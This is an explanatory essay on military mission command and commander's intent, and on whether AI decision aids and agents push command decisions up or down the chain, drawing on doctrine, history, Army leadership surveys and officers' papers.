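# Mission command and commander's intent as a way to delegate judgment to AI tools

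## What are mission command and commander's intent, and which AI tools are in question?

Mission command is an approach to military command in which superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under its opposite, detailed command, superiors prescribe how to do the task and make most of the decisions themselves. Most Western armed forces aspire to mission command, and they usually trace it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which lets subordinates act when the plan no longer fits the situation.

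Armies developed mission command for people, who train together, learn each other's habits and answer for what they do. Armies are now adding software to it. Some of that software picks out vehicles in drone footage, some drafts plans for a staff, and some pursues a goal over many steps without asking for approval. Mission command requires a lot of the people who practise it, and whether it can include these tools depends on those requirements.

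### The seven principles

The standard American text is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). *Mission Command* defines its subject as the Army's approach to command and control, one that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Command and control is the broader term for exercising authority over forces by any method. The Army argues for this method largely from the limits of what a commander can know. War is chaotic, and no plan covers everything. No one person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them, and the officer on the spot often understands the fight better than headquarters does. AI might change that last point by giving headquarters as good a picture of the fight as the officer has.

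The July 2019 edition still appears to be the current one. *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, a reference page from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks, lists it as the successor to the 2012 manuals and shows nothing later. Two later Army publications cover related subjects but are not new editions of ADP 6-0. In May 2026, DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, presented Army Doctrine Note 1-26, which covers how to split a single static headquarters into smaller, scattered ones. In October 2026, the Army issued *How The Army Fights*, a 46-page guide that Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) describes as focused on the operational and strategic levels of war.

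The Army lists seven principles, beginning with competence. Commanders decide how much to delegate based on how well their subordinates can do the job, which subordinates learn through training, schooling and experience. The second principle is mutual trust, the confidence of commanders, subordinates and partners that they can rely on one another. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgment they have seen at work, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect the commander to stand by the result. The Army sees few quick ways to build this trust, but it acknowledges that in a large war, where units move quickly between commanders, officers must assume a basic level of trust in strangers who learned the same doctrine.

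Shared understanding means a common grasp of the situation, the purpose and the problem. It takes time to build and it decays. The Army cares more that people agree on the outcome than on the method, so people who share an understanding can reach different solutions. The Army also accepts that each echelon, or level in the chain of command, will see the situation a little differently.

The commander's intent is the principle that unifies the others. It may include the broader purpose of the operation, the key tasks the whole force must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Commanders write it themselves and, where they can, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask what it means. Soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it without the written order, and the Army warns that anything longer than a brief paragraph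 is probably too long. It must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. The staff bases its courses of action (the candidate plans from which the commander chooses) on the intent during planning, and subordinates may improvise within its limits during execution.

Commanders put this in writing through mission orders, which state what result they want and why, but not how to get it. Mission orders are a way of writing orders, not a separate type. How much detail they need varies even within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the fighting on the ground afterwards needs much less of it.

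Subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to exercise disciplined initiative. They follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, then act within the intent and report when they can. The Army tells them to consider whether the benefits of acting outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action will further the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they call the commander and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or the opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders.

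The other principles depend on the seventh, risk acceptance, because commanders who punish every good-faith mistake in training will not get initiative in battle. The Army distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, by which it means staking the force without reasonable information about the likely outcome.

Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they remain accountable for how their subordinates use that authority. They also decide how much control to keep, based on factors such as the unit's training, the level of trust, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the task, and how closely several units must coordinate. Crossing a river under fire, for example, requires tighter control than a pursuit.

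### The bridge and the ford

To illustrate the difference, suppose a battalion orders one of its companies to destroy a bridge by 0600 so that enemy reserves cannot cross the river. The company, whose radio has failed, reaches the bridge before dawn and finds it already down, but the enemy is gathering at a ford farther along the bank.

Suppose first that the captain received only the task of destroying the bridge by 0600. The bridge is down and the deadline has not passed, so the order gives the company nothing more to do. The captain can wait, send a runner back for instructions or withdraw. He would be obeying the order in each case, but the enemy would still cross at the ford. A more detailed order, with the route, the placement of the charges and the minute of detonation, would have helped him even less.

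If the captain knows the intent, he can see that destroying the bridge was only a means of keeping the reserves on the far bank, and that this purpose is still unmet. He takes the company to the ford, blocks it with whatever explosives and weapons he has, and reports when he finds a working radio. The Army's rules require him to depart from the letter of the order because he cannot reach his commander, the opportunity will not last, and the action serves the intent.

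The hard part is judging the risk to the wider operation. The battalion may plan to use that ford itself at noon, in which case the captain would stop the enemy by cratering the approaches but also wreck his own side's counterattack. An intent that described the full end state (reserves held on the far bank until noon, the ford usable afterwards) would steer him towards covering the ford with fire instead. If the intent doesn't cover this, he has to guess. The quality of his guess depends on his competence and how well he understands the battalion's plan, while his willingness to guess depends on whether he trusts the battalion commander to back him if he gets it wrong.

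### Prussian origins and the 2012 revival

The usual account, given in Harvard's *Airmen and Mission Command*, traces the practice to October 1806, when Napoleon beat the Prussian army in the twin battles of Jena-Auerstädt and exposed failings that prompted reform. (The U.S. Army's own manual misdates Jena to 1809.) One result was directive command, under which the commander of an army explained his general intent to his division commanders and left the details to them. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, carried the idea further. He held that no plan was certain beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who kept intervening in person took on others' work and did it badly. After three wars between 1864 and 1870, the German army wrote the method, known in German as *Auftragstaktik* (literally "mission tactics"), into its regulations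 of 1888.

According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, Prussian generals delegated mainly because technology had made nineteenth-century armies too fast and too widely spread for one man to direct. Better technology might therefore make delegation unnecessary, and the article quotes a 1990s prediction that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command". The article disagrees and argues for keeping mission command, drawing on John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist. Boyd described the German practice as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to make his actions serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how he does so.

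The Germans themselves may not have kept this contract faithfully. According to a commentary published by the Australian Army Research Centre, the historian David Stahel holds that *Auftragstaktik* never had a "golden age" and that officers in the Prussian and later German armies understood it in different ways, with some never adopting it. The history is therefore stronger evidence that armies have found the idea of mission command useful than that any army ever practiced it throughout.

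The U.S. Army had an early version of mission command in its Field Service Regulations of 1905, which told officers to stress the objective and leave the means open whenever the situation might change before an order arrived. In the 1980s, the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine called for mission command, and the Marine Corps adopted it as part of maneuver warfare, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS).

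The current revival of mission command began in 2012, when General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a white paper on it. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) attributes the revival to experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralized control could not keep pace with events. The Army published new doctrine that May but stretched the term too far. "Mission command" replaced "command and control" and came to mean a philosophy, a staff function and the staff's computer systems. The 2019 edition reversed this by bringing back "command and control" for the general activity and keeping "mission command" for the approach, according to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019). It also added competence as a seventh principle, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Empowering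 a Mission Command Climate* highlights. Practice remained a separate problem, and General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

### NATO and Australian wording

NATO's capstone publication, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), includes mission command among its enduring tenets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *bite-size doctrine* summarises mission command as relying on trust, mutual understanding and clear communication, which is close to the American list. NATO's formal definition is looser. It refers to "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution" and to describing the what "without necessarily prescribing the 'how'". The word "necessarily" leaves room for a superior to prescribe the how, whereas the U.S. Army wants such directives kept out of mission orders entirely.

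*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also objects that readers of the NATO definition tend to conclude that a superior delegates only the execution, and that some writers reduce it to "centralised planning and decentralised execution". That reading doesn't distinguish mission command from the Russian system, where subordinates also carry out their orders in a decentralized way. The two systems differ in who decides. Even Jensen and Kwon, who favour mission command, define mission-type orders in almost exactly those words. The distinction matters for AI because a tool that plans centrally and sends finished tasks down to units would meet the loose definition but not the strict one, since the captain at the ford would carry out the plan without deciding anything himself.

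Australia's forces borrowed mission command in the 1990s through American and British advocates, according to The Forge, the Australian military's professional education site. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) replaced a "unitary concept of mission command" with a spectrum that has mission command towards one end and prescriptive command towards the other. It keeps the same seven principles and adds an eighth, verification. The new edition also expands on commanders' accountability, to repair a shortcoming that the country's Afghanistan Inquiry had identified.

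Australian doctrine differs less from American doctrine than it seems to, since the U.S. Army also expects commanders to adjust their control and check on subordinates. But the Australians make checking a principle in its own right, which has some value, especially when commanders may be checking a machine's output. They also insist that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology".

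### Three kinds of AI tool

AI tools differ in how much of a person's work they take over. Some detect and filter information to select what people look at, and others draft and recommend possible actions. Both kinds are AI decision aids, because a person still makes the decision. An AI agent, by contrast, is a model with tools and memory that takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one.

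The best-known American tool for detecting and filtering is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest. At the bridge, it might have shown the battalion, before the company set out, that the span was down and that vehicles were gathering at the ford. In an unofficial draft of its training material, the *Mission Command Specialist Manual* (2026), the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team at the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa assures users that Maven changes none of the principles of mission command, only the quality, speed and integration of the information behind them. The assurance is less convincing because the manual lists the principles incorrectly. It omits competence, adds "collaborative, inclusive leadership", which is not among the seven, and keeps "prudent risk", a term the Army rescinded in 2019.

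Such tools need a network to reach the people who fight. The Army is building one called Next Generation Command and Control, which joins applications, data, computing infrastructure and radio links (U.S. Army, *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge*, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that two divisions experimented with it for more than a year and that III Armored Corps was receiving the baseline version by late summer 2026. It also reported a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that gaps in information could hinder the Army's modernization of its battlefield network. At an exercise in July 2026, the captain of a mechanized infantry company used one of the network's handheld devices to coordinate with her unit. The software therefore reaches the level of the company at the bridge, well below the large headquarters where staffs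 usually work with data.

The AI tools that draft and recommend are mostly language models. The Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) offers its personnel commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil. A staff can use one to summarize reports, write a first draft of an order or set out several courses of action. The Army's doctrine writers were among the users by February 2026. According to DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026), their directorate trains every writer in the basics, plans to have one expert in each division of the office, and has built a tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples. The gains so far are small. One of the officers in charge advises colleagues to treat the software "like a resourceful and motivated young officer" who might not know everything. That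 comparison could imply delegating judgment to the software, because mission command delegates judgment to young officers.

Tools that act need more careful definition because "autonomous" covers very different machines. A loitering munition circles until it finds a target, within parameters that people set beforehand, whereas an AI agent works out the intermediate steps itself. Jensen and Kwon imagine a soldier telling an autonomous swarm the objective, the wider purpose and any limits, and getting back an estimate of the chance of success. Their opening scene, set in 2028, shows an infantry company fighting alongside armed ground robots.

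As of late 2026, the Army's newest guidance still presents much of this as an ambition. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026) reports that the Army wants AI to process sensor data and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing on it. In the guidance, the Army also concedes that its force cannot yet deliver the range, mass, tempo and precision it wants at the scale required.

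All three kinds of tool carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output over their own evidence, or to miss what the machine misses. It worsens under time pressure. A captain with automation bias would trust a screen that showed no enemy at the ford over the sound of engines from that direction.

### The Army's question

The U.S. Army has made these worries a research topic. Its Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), formed by merging its training and doctrine command with its futures command, published the topic with summaries of thirteen papers by officers and other students at the Air Force's schools. Several summaries describe a paper as answering "the prompt" or "the query", which suggests that a language model wrote them, so they are more reliable for finding the papers than for learning what the papers argue. They still show disagreement about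 what happens when AI gives every echelon the same picture at the same moment. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders will have less need to delegate, while Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald expects a common picture to let subordinates operate more independently.

In T2COM's *Mission Command*, the Army asks how commanders and staffs can bring AI into their decisions and battle command systems while still enabling mission command. More narrowly, it asks "What risks does AI introduce into the trust between senior and subordinate commanders?" and "How does AI improve or degrade a disciplined initiative?"

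## Do armies practise mission command well enough for it to serve as a model?

Many officers say that the U.S. Army professes mission command more than it practises it, and that headquarters keep taking back decisions they claim to have delegated. If they are right, the Army is wrong to assume, when it asks what AI might do to trust and initiative, that its units have enough of both to lose. AI tools designed around mission command would also go to units that work in some other way.

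An American colonel describes one such case in Small Wars Journal. Kurdish fighters he was supporting had come under mortar fire, and he had an observation post less than 500 metres away, so he fired mortars of his own. A general radioed to ask whether Americans were under fire. Told that they weren't yet, he ordered a ceasefire because the decision wasn't the colonel's to make. The colonel considers this a symptom of military culture rather than an isolated case. The general may have had good reasons, since firing on behalf of an ally can carry political risks that are hard to see from the front, but a commander who wants to keep such decisions can say so in the order.

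From the Green Notebook's *What's Really Wrong with Mission Command* (2019) blames the Army's promotion system. A single evaluation of "Highly Qualified", which sounds like praise, can jeopardise an officer's chances of command. Officers therefore play it safe, micromanage, and give senior people tasks that a promising sergeant or lieutenant would once have handled. In August 2025 Captain Benjamin Daniels, an Air Force officer writing in the U.S. Army's *Special Warfare Journal*, still objected to distant headquarters making snap judgments about tactical details. He wants superiors to ask whether their order was clear before they step in.

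These opinion pieces by frustrated officers explain well why an army might fail to delegate, but they can't show how often that happens.

### Two meanings of mission command

Some of the disagreement is about the term itself. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017), an article in the National Defense University's journal, distinguishes two uses of it. In joint doctrine, which covers all the American services, mission command is one of many ways to command, better suited to some situations (such as a unit cut off from its headquarters) than to others. The Army at the time treated it as a philosophy of command, and so as the best way in general. Hill and Niemi accept the first use but reject the second, arguing that an officer who starts by assuming he should delegate never learns to ask whether he should.

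They also don't think history supports the premise. They argue that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions, and that the musket armies of Gustavus Adolphus won by bringing their units under tighter control. They also don't accept that fast decisions on the spot are always worth having, and point out that General Custer was exercising mission command when he was defeated at the Little Bighorn.

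Mission command rests on the hope that a subordinate who knows the intent will act much as his superior would have done with the same information. Hill and Niemi think this asks too much, because a few officers are brilliant, a few are fools and most muddle through. Officers who receive the same intent will therefore act on it in quite different ways. This variation is useful when an army needs to find a new solution, but harmful when it needs several units to move together.

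As an alternative they propose "flexive command", in which the degree of delegation changes with the situation. The decision should go to whoever best understands what is happening and what to do about it, provided that person can decide in time. It could be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. To find the right level, a commander asks four questions:

- How fast do decisions come, and can anyone control their pace?
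- How complex are the problems?
- How costly is it to communicate, in time, accuracy and detail?
- What would failure mean strategically and politically?

Delegating control makes more sense when decisions must be made quickly, communications are poor or many operations are under way at once. Strategic risk is a reason to keep control at a higher level, and so is a problem that needs expertise a small unit lacks. Hill and Niemi illustrate the need for outside expertise with Apollo 13, whose crew needed engineers on the ground to help them build an air filter.

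The failed radio and the gathering enemy are both reasons for the captain at the ford to make the decision himself. The battalion's plan to cross there at noon is a reason for his superiors to make it, because he may not know of the plan. Hill and Niemi's concept of flexive command doesn't resolve this conflict, and they admit that it makes few simple prescriptions.

The U.S. Army conceded part of Hill and Niemi's case when its 2019 manual brought back "command and control" as the general term. Australian joint doctrine went further with its spectrum of command, although a commentary from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that the Australian Army's idea of mission command already included a spectrum, from detailed to guided command. The U.S. Army still favours delegation by default, whereas Hill and Niemi want doctrine to favour neither delegation nor control.

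Armies have a practical reason to keep leaning towards delegation. A headquarters can take back control of a decision in seconds, but a captain needs longer to get used to making decisions. If an army delegates only when the radios fail, its people will have to do something they have rarely practised at a critical moment.

### What soldiers report

The best figures on practice come from the Army's own leadership survey, and they are more favourable than the critics suggest. The *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) reports answers from 20,015 soldiers ranked from sergeant to colonel. They rated their immediate superior on six behaviours, such as stating the result wanted instead of the method, that match the Army's principles of mission command at the time. Depending on the behaviour, 71% to 78% of full-time soldiers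 rated their superior effective, and 8% to 13% rated their superior ineffective.

Answers about the unit as a whole varied a lot by rank. The figures below are for full-time soldiers.

| Share giving a favourable answer | Sergeants and staff sergeants | Lieutenants and captains | Majors to colonels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit members have the power to make decisions about their duties | 62% | 74% | 83% |
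| Unit members may learn from honest mistakes | 63% | 74% | 85% |
| Satisfied with their own freedom in doing their duties | 62% | 70% | 85% |
| Trust within the unit is at least moderate | 71% | 85% | 91% |

The people who delegate are thus happier with it than the people they delegate to. Riley and colleagues also cite a 2013 Army task force, which found that junior officers were less convinced than senior ones that higher headquarters let them use initiative or take risks. The task force thought inexperience might explain this, but senior officers could just as easily be overestimating how much freedom they give.

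These numbers have several limitations. Only 12.3% of the soldiers invited took part, and among full-time junior sergeants, the least satisfied group, fewer than one in ten did. The survey's small margin of error accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for any difference in views between soldiers who responded and those who ignored the email. Only 7% of the full-time respondents were on deployment when they answered, so most were describing life in garrison and training. The survey is also more than a decade old and predates both the 2019 manual and current AI tools.

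It is also doubtful whether the survey measures mission command separately from general leadership. Soldiers' ratings of their superior on the six behaviours correlated at 0.91 with their ratings of the same person's general leadership skills (1 would be a perfect correlation). Riley and colleagues read this as a sign that mission command and good leadership go together. A simpler explanation is that soldiers who like their superior rate them highly on everything.

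Hinds and Steele, in *Military Review* in 2012, summarise the 2010 edition of the Army's annual leadership survey, taken before the Army revived mission command. Thirty percent of respondents said that their unit had a zero-defect mentality, meaning that it tolerated no mistakes, and 24% believed that superiors held honest mistakes against them. *2013 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Hatfield and colleagues, 2014) again found that about three-quarters of leaders were rated effective on mission command. Respondents trusted superiors two levels up less than immediate ones, and blamed self-interest, poor communication and a lack of integrity or concern for subordinates. This lower trust matters because a subordinate's actions are supposed to fit the intent of the commander two levels up.

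### Trust in the institution

A soldier can trust his own commander and still doubt that the Army will let either of them use their judgment. Ryan Orsini, an Army officer, bases his argument on this distinction in *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019). He starts from two gaps that the military scholar Eitan Shamir identified in armies that import mission command. The army first adopts only the parts of the idea that suit it, and then, out of habit, departs from the doctrine it has written.

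Orsini adds a third gap, in trust. Unit trust grows or shrinks daily as leaders and their teams deal with each other. Institutional trust is the shared confidence that the Army will let units act on their own initiative. When a chief of staff calls for less micromanagement but detailed orders keep coming, soldiers learn to take the next such call less seriously too. Orsini considers the 2019 manual a good handbook for building unit trust but sees no equivalent for institutional trust, and he concludes that Army mission command is running "a large deficit".

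He doesn't measure the deficit. He bases his claim that institutional trust matters more than anything else for trust within a group on research into how citizens' trust in the state affects their trust in one another, which is a different setting from an infantry battalion. Still, the lower trust in superiors two levels up and the career pressure that From the Green Notebook describes are what one would expect if he were right.

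The problem extends beyond the United States. In 2022, NATO raised mission command from one component of its command philosophy to the overarching one. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025), in *Multinational Mission Command*, interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and found that the alliance's commanders lack some of the means that help national armies practise it. René Ochs of the German armed forces, in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units*, finds that NATO members understand and apply mission command differently, which affects how willing superiors are to hand over trust and responsibility. Mission command can be hard to practise even within a single army. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers and called the practice "far from straightforward".

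An AI tool designed for mission command in NATO would therefore have no single practice to support. A German captain and an officer from another member state could read the same commander's intent and disagree about how much freedom it gives them.

### The reply, and the case of Ukraine

Defenders of mission command have two answers, one of which is that soldiers already practise it. According to the foreword to a 2016 Army Press collection of case studies, American soldiers had "consistently demonstrated mission command" for more than a decade. But Orsini says that in the same wars, in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army kept command centralized in practice even though it spread out its headquarters, because it was pursuing near-perfect information. Case studies can show that some units delegated well, but not that most did.

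The better answer is that doctrine describes an aim. No army lives up to its manual, and a standard can be useful because people fall short of it. On this view, the remedy is training. Sjøgren and Nilsson recommend that commanders make sure their staffs read and discuss the doctrine, and that they arrange exercises that require people to take sensible risks. A book chapter published by POGO, an American watchdog group, likewise argues that the military has given too much attention to technology and too little to developing people.

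The Army's figures suggest that reading about mission command does little by itself to change how leaders practise it. Between 2013 and 2015, the share of full-time leaders who were at least somewhat familiar with the mission command manual rose from 59% to 75%, yet Riley and colleagues found no notable change in how subordinates rated their superiors' practice of mission command. Two years is a short time to change an army's habits, and the survey is a crude measure, but the results don't support the idea that publishing and teaching the doctrine is enough.

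In early 2022, Ukraine held off a larger Russian army. If its small units did so by acting on their own initiative, then an army with Soviet roots made decentralized command work in a major war, which might be stronger evidence than any survey.

Even then, the units' initiative would not prove that doctrine or training caused it. The opening weeks of an invasion are fast and chaotic, and headquarters have more to decide than they can handle. Hill and Niemi's four questions would favour giving subordinates more control in those conditions whatever the doctrine said, so small units may have acted on their own because nobody could direct them. Success in those weeks also would not show how the same army commands once the front has settled and headquarters can follow events closely again.

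### AI in a cautious headquarters

On this evidence, mission command is a reasonable standard for judging AI tools, though it poorly describes how the units that will receive them work. Most American soldiers report a fair amount of freedom, but junior sergeants report the least, and the pressures that lead officers to micromanage have little to do with software.

A tool could easily strengthen those pressures. Sjøgren (2022), writing about military staffs in general, finds that without a commander's attention they drift into a bureaucratic logic of "rationality, control, and optimisation" and produce predictable textbook solutions. Such a staff could use a language model to produce those solutions faster. It could also write far more detailed orders, because the detail would take less time to write. A battalion commander who expects to be blamed for his captains' mistakes has good reason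 to use a live map to correct them, while one who expects his own superiors to back him could use the same map to tell his captains what lies beyond the next hill and let them decide how to act.

This also complicates any test of AI in an exercise. If a brigade commander with a new AI system overrules his battalions ten times in a day, that number means little without a count of how often he overruled them before he had the system.

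## Does AI move decisions up the chain of command?

The argument that AI centralizes command starts from the fact that a commander can only overrule a decision he hears about in time. For most of history, commanders heard about most decisions too late. At the bridge, the battalion commander knew nothing about the ford until the captain's report reached him. Suppose he now has a drone over the river and software at headquarters that marks vehicles in its video. He sees the enemy gathering as soon as the captain does, perhaps sooner. Nobody has to describe the scene to him, so he can give an order in seconds. Keeping quiet is also riskier than before, because if the captain gets it wrong, investigators will ask why the commander watched and did nothing.

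So he gives the order, which may well be a good one. But the captain learns from it to expect word from headquarters at the next river. He knows that if he acts first he may have to undo his work and explain himself, so he waits. After a year of this, he has stopped looking for fords and relies on headquarters to find them.

Any step in this story can fail. The video may not show everything the captain can see, a commander who could intervene may decide not to, and a captain may keep acting first if his commander has a record of letting him. The argument therefore depends on how officers behave when their communications improve, which armies have been able to observe for about 170 years.

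### From the telegraph to live drone video

An article published in both Defense One (2017) and Nextgov (2017) claims that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralized control, on the battlefield and in business. It cites complaints from Prussian generals about constant telegrams from higher headquarters and from American soldiers about radios in the Second World War. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) begins with the Crimean War of 1853–56, when generals in England discovered they could telegraph daily plans to the front. Van Creveld's history, *Command in war*, covers wires with railways and rifles in one chapter and the helicopter with the computer in another.

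In Vietnam, an infantry battalion commander might have the commanders of his brigade, division and corps all circling above him in helicopters, watching the same fight and offering advice or giving orders, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016). The White House could also reach him by telephone. StrategyPage is a commentary site, and it describes a common predicament rather than a particular battle. A corps commander in a helicopter had to fly to the battle and could hover over only one at a time, a limit that later disappeared.

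Live video from drones let him stay at his desk. Singer, a defence analyst, calls the officers who took advantage of this "tactical generals". One four-star general told him proudly of spending two hours watching video from a Predator drone until he was certain that a compound held insurgents. The general then ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. In Iraq, a brigadier general watching a Predator feed in Baghdad radioed a special operations captain, four layers below him, to tell him where to put individual soldiers. In Afghanistan, a Marine officer got orders from three senior commanders at once. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base. (He seized the town.)

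Singer concedes that nobody knows the commander's intent better than the commander, and that subordinates have lost battles by misreading it. The general with the Predator feed would also have answered for any civilians the bomb killed. Singer objects partly because a general who is doing a captain's job leaves strategic questions unanswered, and no captain can take them over. He also objects to the delay. An Air Force officer told him that information which could have saved lives "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

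In some of Singer's cases, the generals also misread what they saw. During Operation Anaconda, a battle against Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watching live video mistook al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans, because the plan had Americans there. A year later, during the invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near part of his force on an electronic map and berated his land commander because the troops seemed idle. They were actually in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against irregulars in groups too small to get their own symbols on the map. AI could lead to a similar mistake, since a commander looking at a map that marks only what the software recognizes can't tell unrecognized forces from empty ground.

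The evidence is weakest for the last step of the argument, in which subordinates stop acting first. Singer quotes a former Predator squadron commander who worried that a lieutenant who grows up believing "the guys in the back are smarter" would become a general without having made decisions of his own. The commander made this prediction in a 2006 interview with Singer, who has no later evidence that it came true. Some officers reacted in the opposite way. During the attempt to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, leaders in Washington bombarded the commander on the scene with so much advice that he turned his radios off.

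Singer's material comes largely from interviews, many of them anonymous, and people are less likely to tell stories about generals who watched a feed and didn't intervene. The wars he describes were also fought against enemies who could do little to American communications. The Prussian example counts against the claim that better communications always centralize command, because the army whose generals complained about telegrams also wrote *Auftragstaktik* into its regulations. Singer himself praises General George Marshall, who had radio and teletype in the Second World War but set only broad goals. Each new device made it easier for officers to intervene, and many did, but others with the same device didn't.

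### What officers expect from AI

U.S. Army leaders saw this temptation as a problem well before language models arrived. In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, admitted that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do" (Breaking Defense, 2017). The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* blames this kind of micromanagement on almost two decades of counterinsurgency, in which officers controlled the air and had unbroken communications and constant video. It argues that those officers, many of them now senior, make decisions several levels too high because the technology makes it easy and they want absolute precision. Their subordinates respond with resentment and distrust.

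Three of the student papers that the U.S. Army summarizes apply the worry to AI and the networks that carry it. Captain Albanese (2025) expects a shared picture to leave commanders less need to delegate, and fears that armies will sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency". In Major Salvatore Corrado's account (2025), superiors who have that picture notice on their data feeds when a tactical commander uses his initiative and departs slightly from what they expected, and they feel compelled to step in. A small surprise of this kind is enough to erode trust, in his view, even if neither side does anything foolish.

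Captain Esther Yoon (2021) describes how decisions can move up the chain of command without a general interfering. When a network links every platform to one operations centre, a large staff shares responsibility for each decision. Its members become risk-averse because nobody wants to be the one who approved a failure, and subordinates get little encouragement to act independently. This describes how a modern headquarters might centralize decisions better than Singer's account does. The problem is also harder to fix, because there is no single officer to restrain. But the Army's summaries of the three papers include no measurements.

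McGiffin (2024), an Army officer, expects the same shift but is much less troubled by it. His paper, *Mission (Command) Complete*, examines the Pentagon's plan to join the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network, known as Joint All-Domain Command and Control. He divides fighting into five functions: sensing, communicating, processing, deciding and acting on the target. He argues that American forces, much like the Prussian generals, delegated because decision-makers were too far from the fight. He says AI now shortens the delays without the need to delegate, and autonomous weapons may replace some subordinate units altogether, so command could move back up without any loss of agility or precision.

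McGiffin thinks intermediate headquarters have become "extraneous and cumbersome", but he also thinks tactical units will need more freedom than mission command usually gives them. Decisions would move both up and down from the middle of the hierarchy. This usefully corrects the idea that they all move in the same direction. The change would also eliminate the battalion and brigade commanders who now turn a distant general's intent into something a captain can use.

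McGiffin's evidence is weaker than his logic. His test case is the early response to COVID-19, when the general in charge of defending North America credited shared data and machine analysis with giving him "decision superiority". But no enemy was jamming radios or attacking headquarters during that response. McGiffin also treats delegation as little more than a remedy for slow communication, whereas the Army's manual adds that war is too chaotic for any plan to cover. Faster analysis doesn't remove that chaos when the enemy is using fast analysis too.

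Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that automation and the speed of future fighting may concentrate command at the political or strategic level and bypass the qualified staff who would otherwise advise on decisions.

### The theater commander and the edge

Two specialists described the choice in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* in February 2024. Alexander Kott had recently retired as chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, and Sidharth Kaushal is a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. They agree on more than the headline suggests, and they were not debating each other.

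Kaushal grants that there is "a perfectly coherent argument" for what he calls the all-empowered theater commander, a senior officer who runs a whole region's war from a single headquarters full of data and computing power. He says that "when everything goes right," such commanders "can be quite lethal." Long-range missiles and cyberattacks can converge on one target from thousands of miles apart, and Kott agrees that somebody at a higher level has to coordinate them. A headquarters, unlike a platoon, can also have the large server farms that the most capable models need, and technical experts are put to better use when they work in one place.

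A central headquarters needs hundreds or thousands of links to its aircraft, ships and ground units, and an enemy can jam the links, hack them or blow them up. Chinese doctrine calls for such attacks. Kaushal therefore concludes that initiative probably has to move to lower levels. Kott notes that two soldiers with a drone can now do a great deal of damage, which also favors moving decisions down, but he says "it's always a mix".

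AI could help the units closest to the fighting, which soldiers call the edge, in two ways. Kaushal suggests that a forward command post could use it to plan complex operations without a large staff, so the post could coordinate as well as a big headquarters while being a smaller target. Kott says that today's command posts, with their tents, vehicles and antennas, survive for minutes on the Russian-Ukrainian front. Small models can also run on portable machines. One American company field-tested a slimmed-down object-recognition program on portable computers that received satellite images through Starlink. One person can carry the equipment, whereas the antenna alone used to weigh 160 pounds and take three men to lift. The images can now be analyzed at the edge, but getting fresh ones still requires a satellite link.

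Kott also wants AI to keep communications working under jamming by detecting failed relays and routing messages around them. This would help a general who wants to direct a captain as much as it would help a captain who needs information, so a more resilient network doesn't favour either side of the argument.

### The price of knowing and the price of asking

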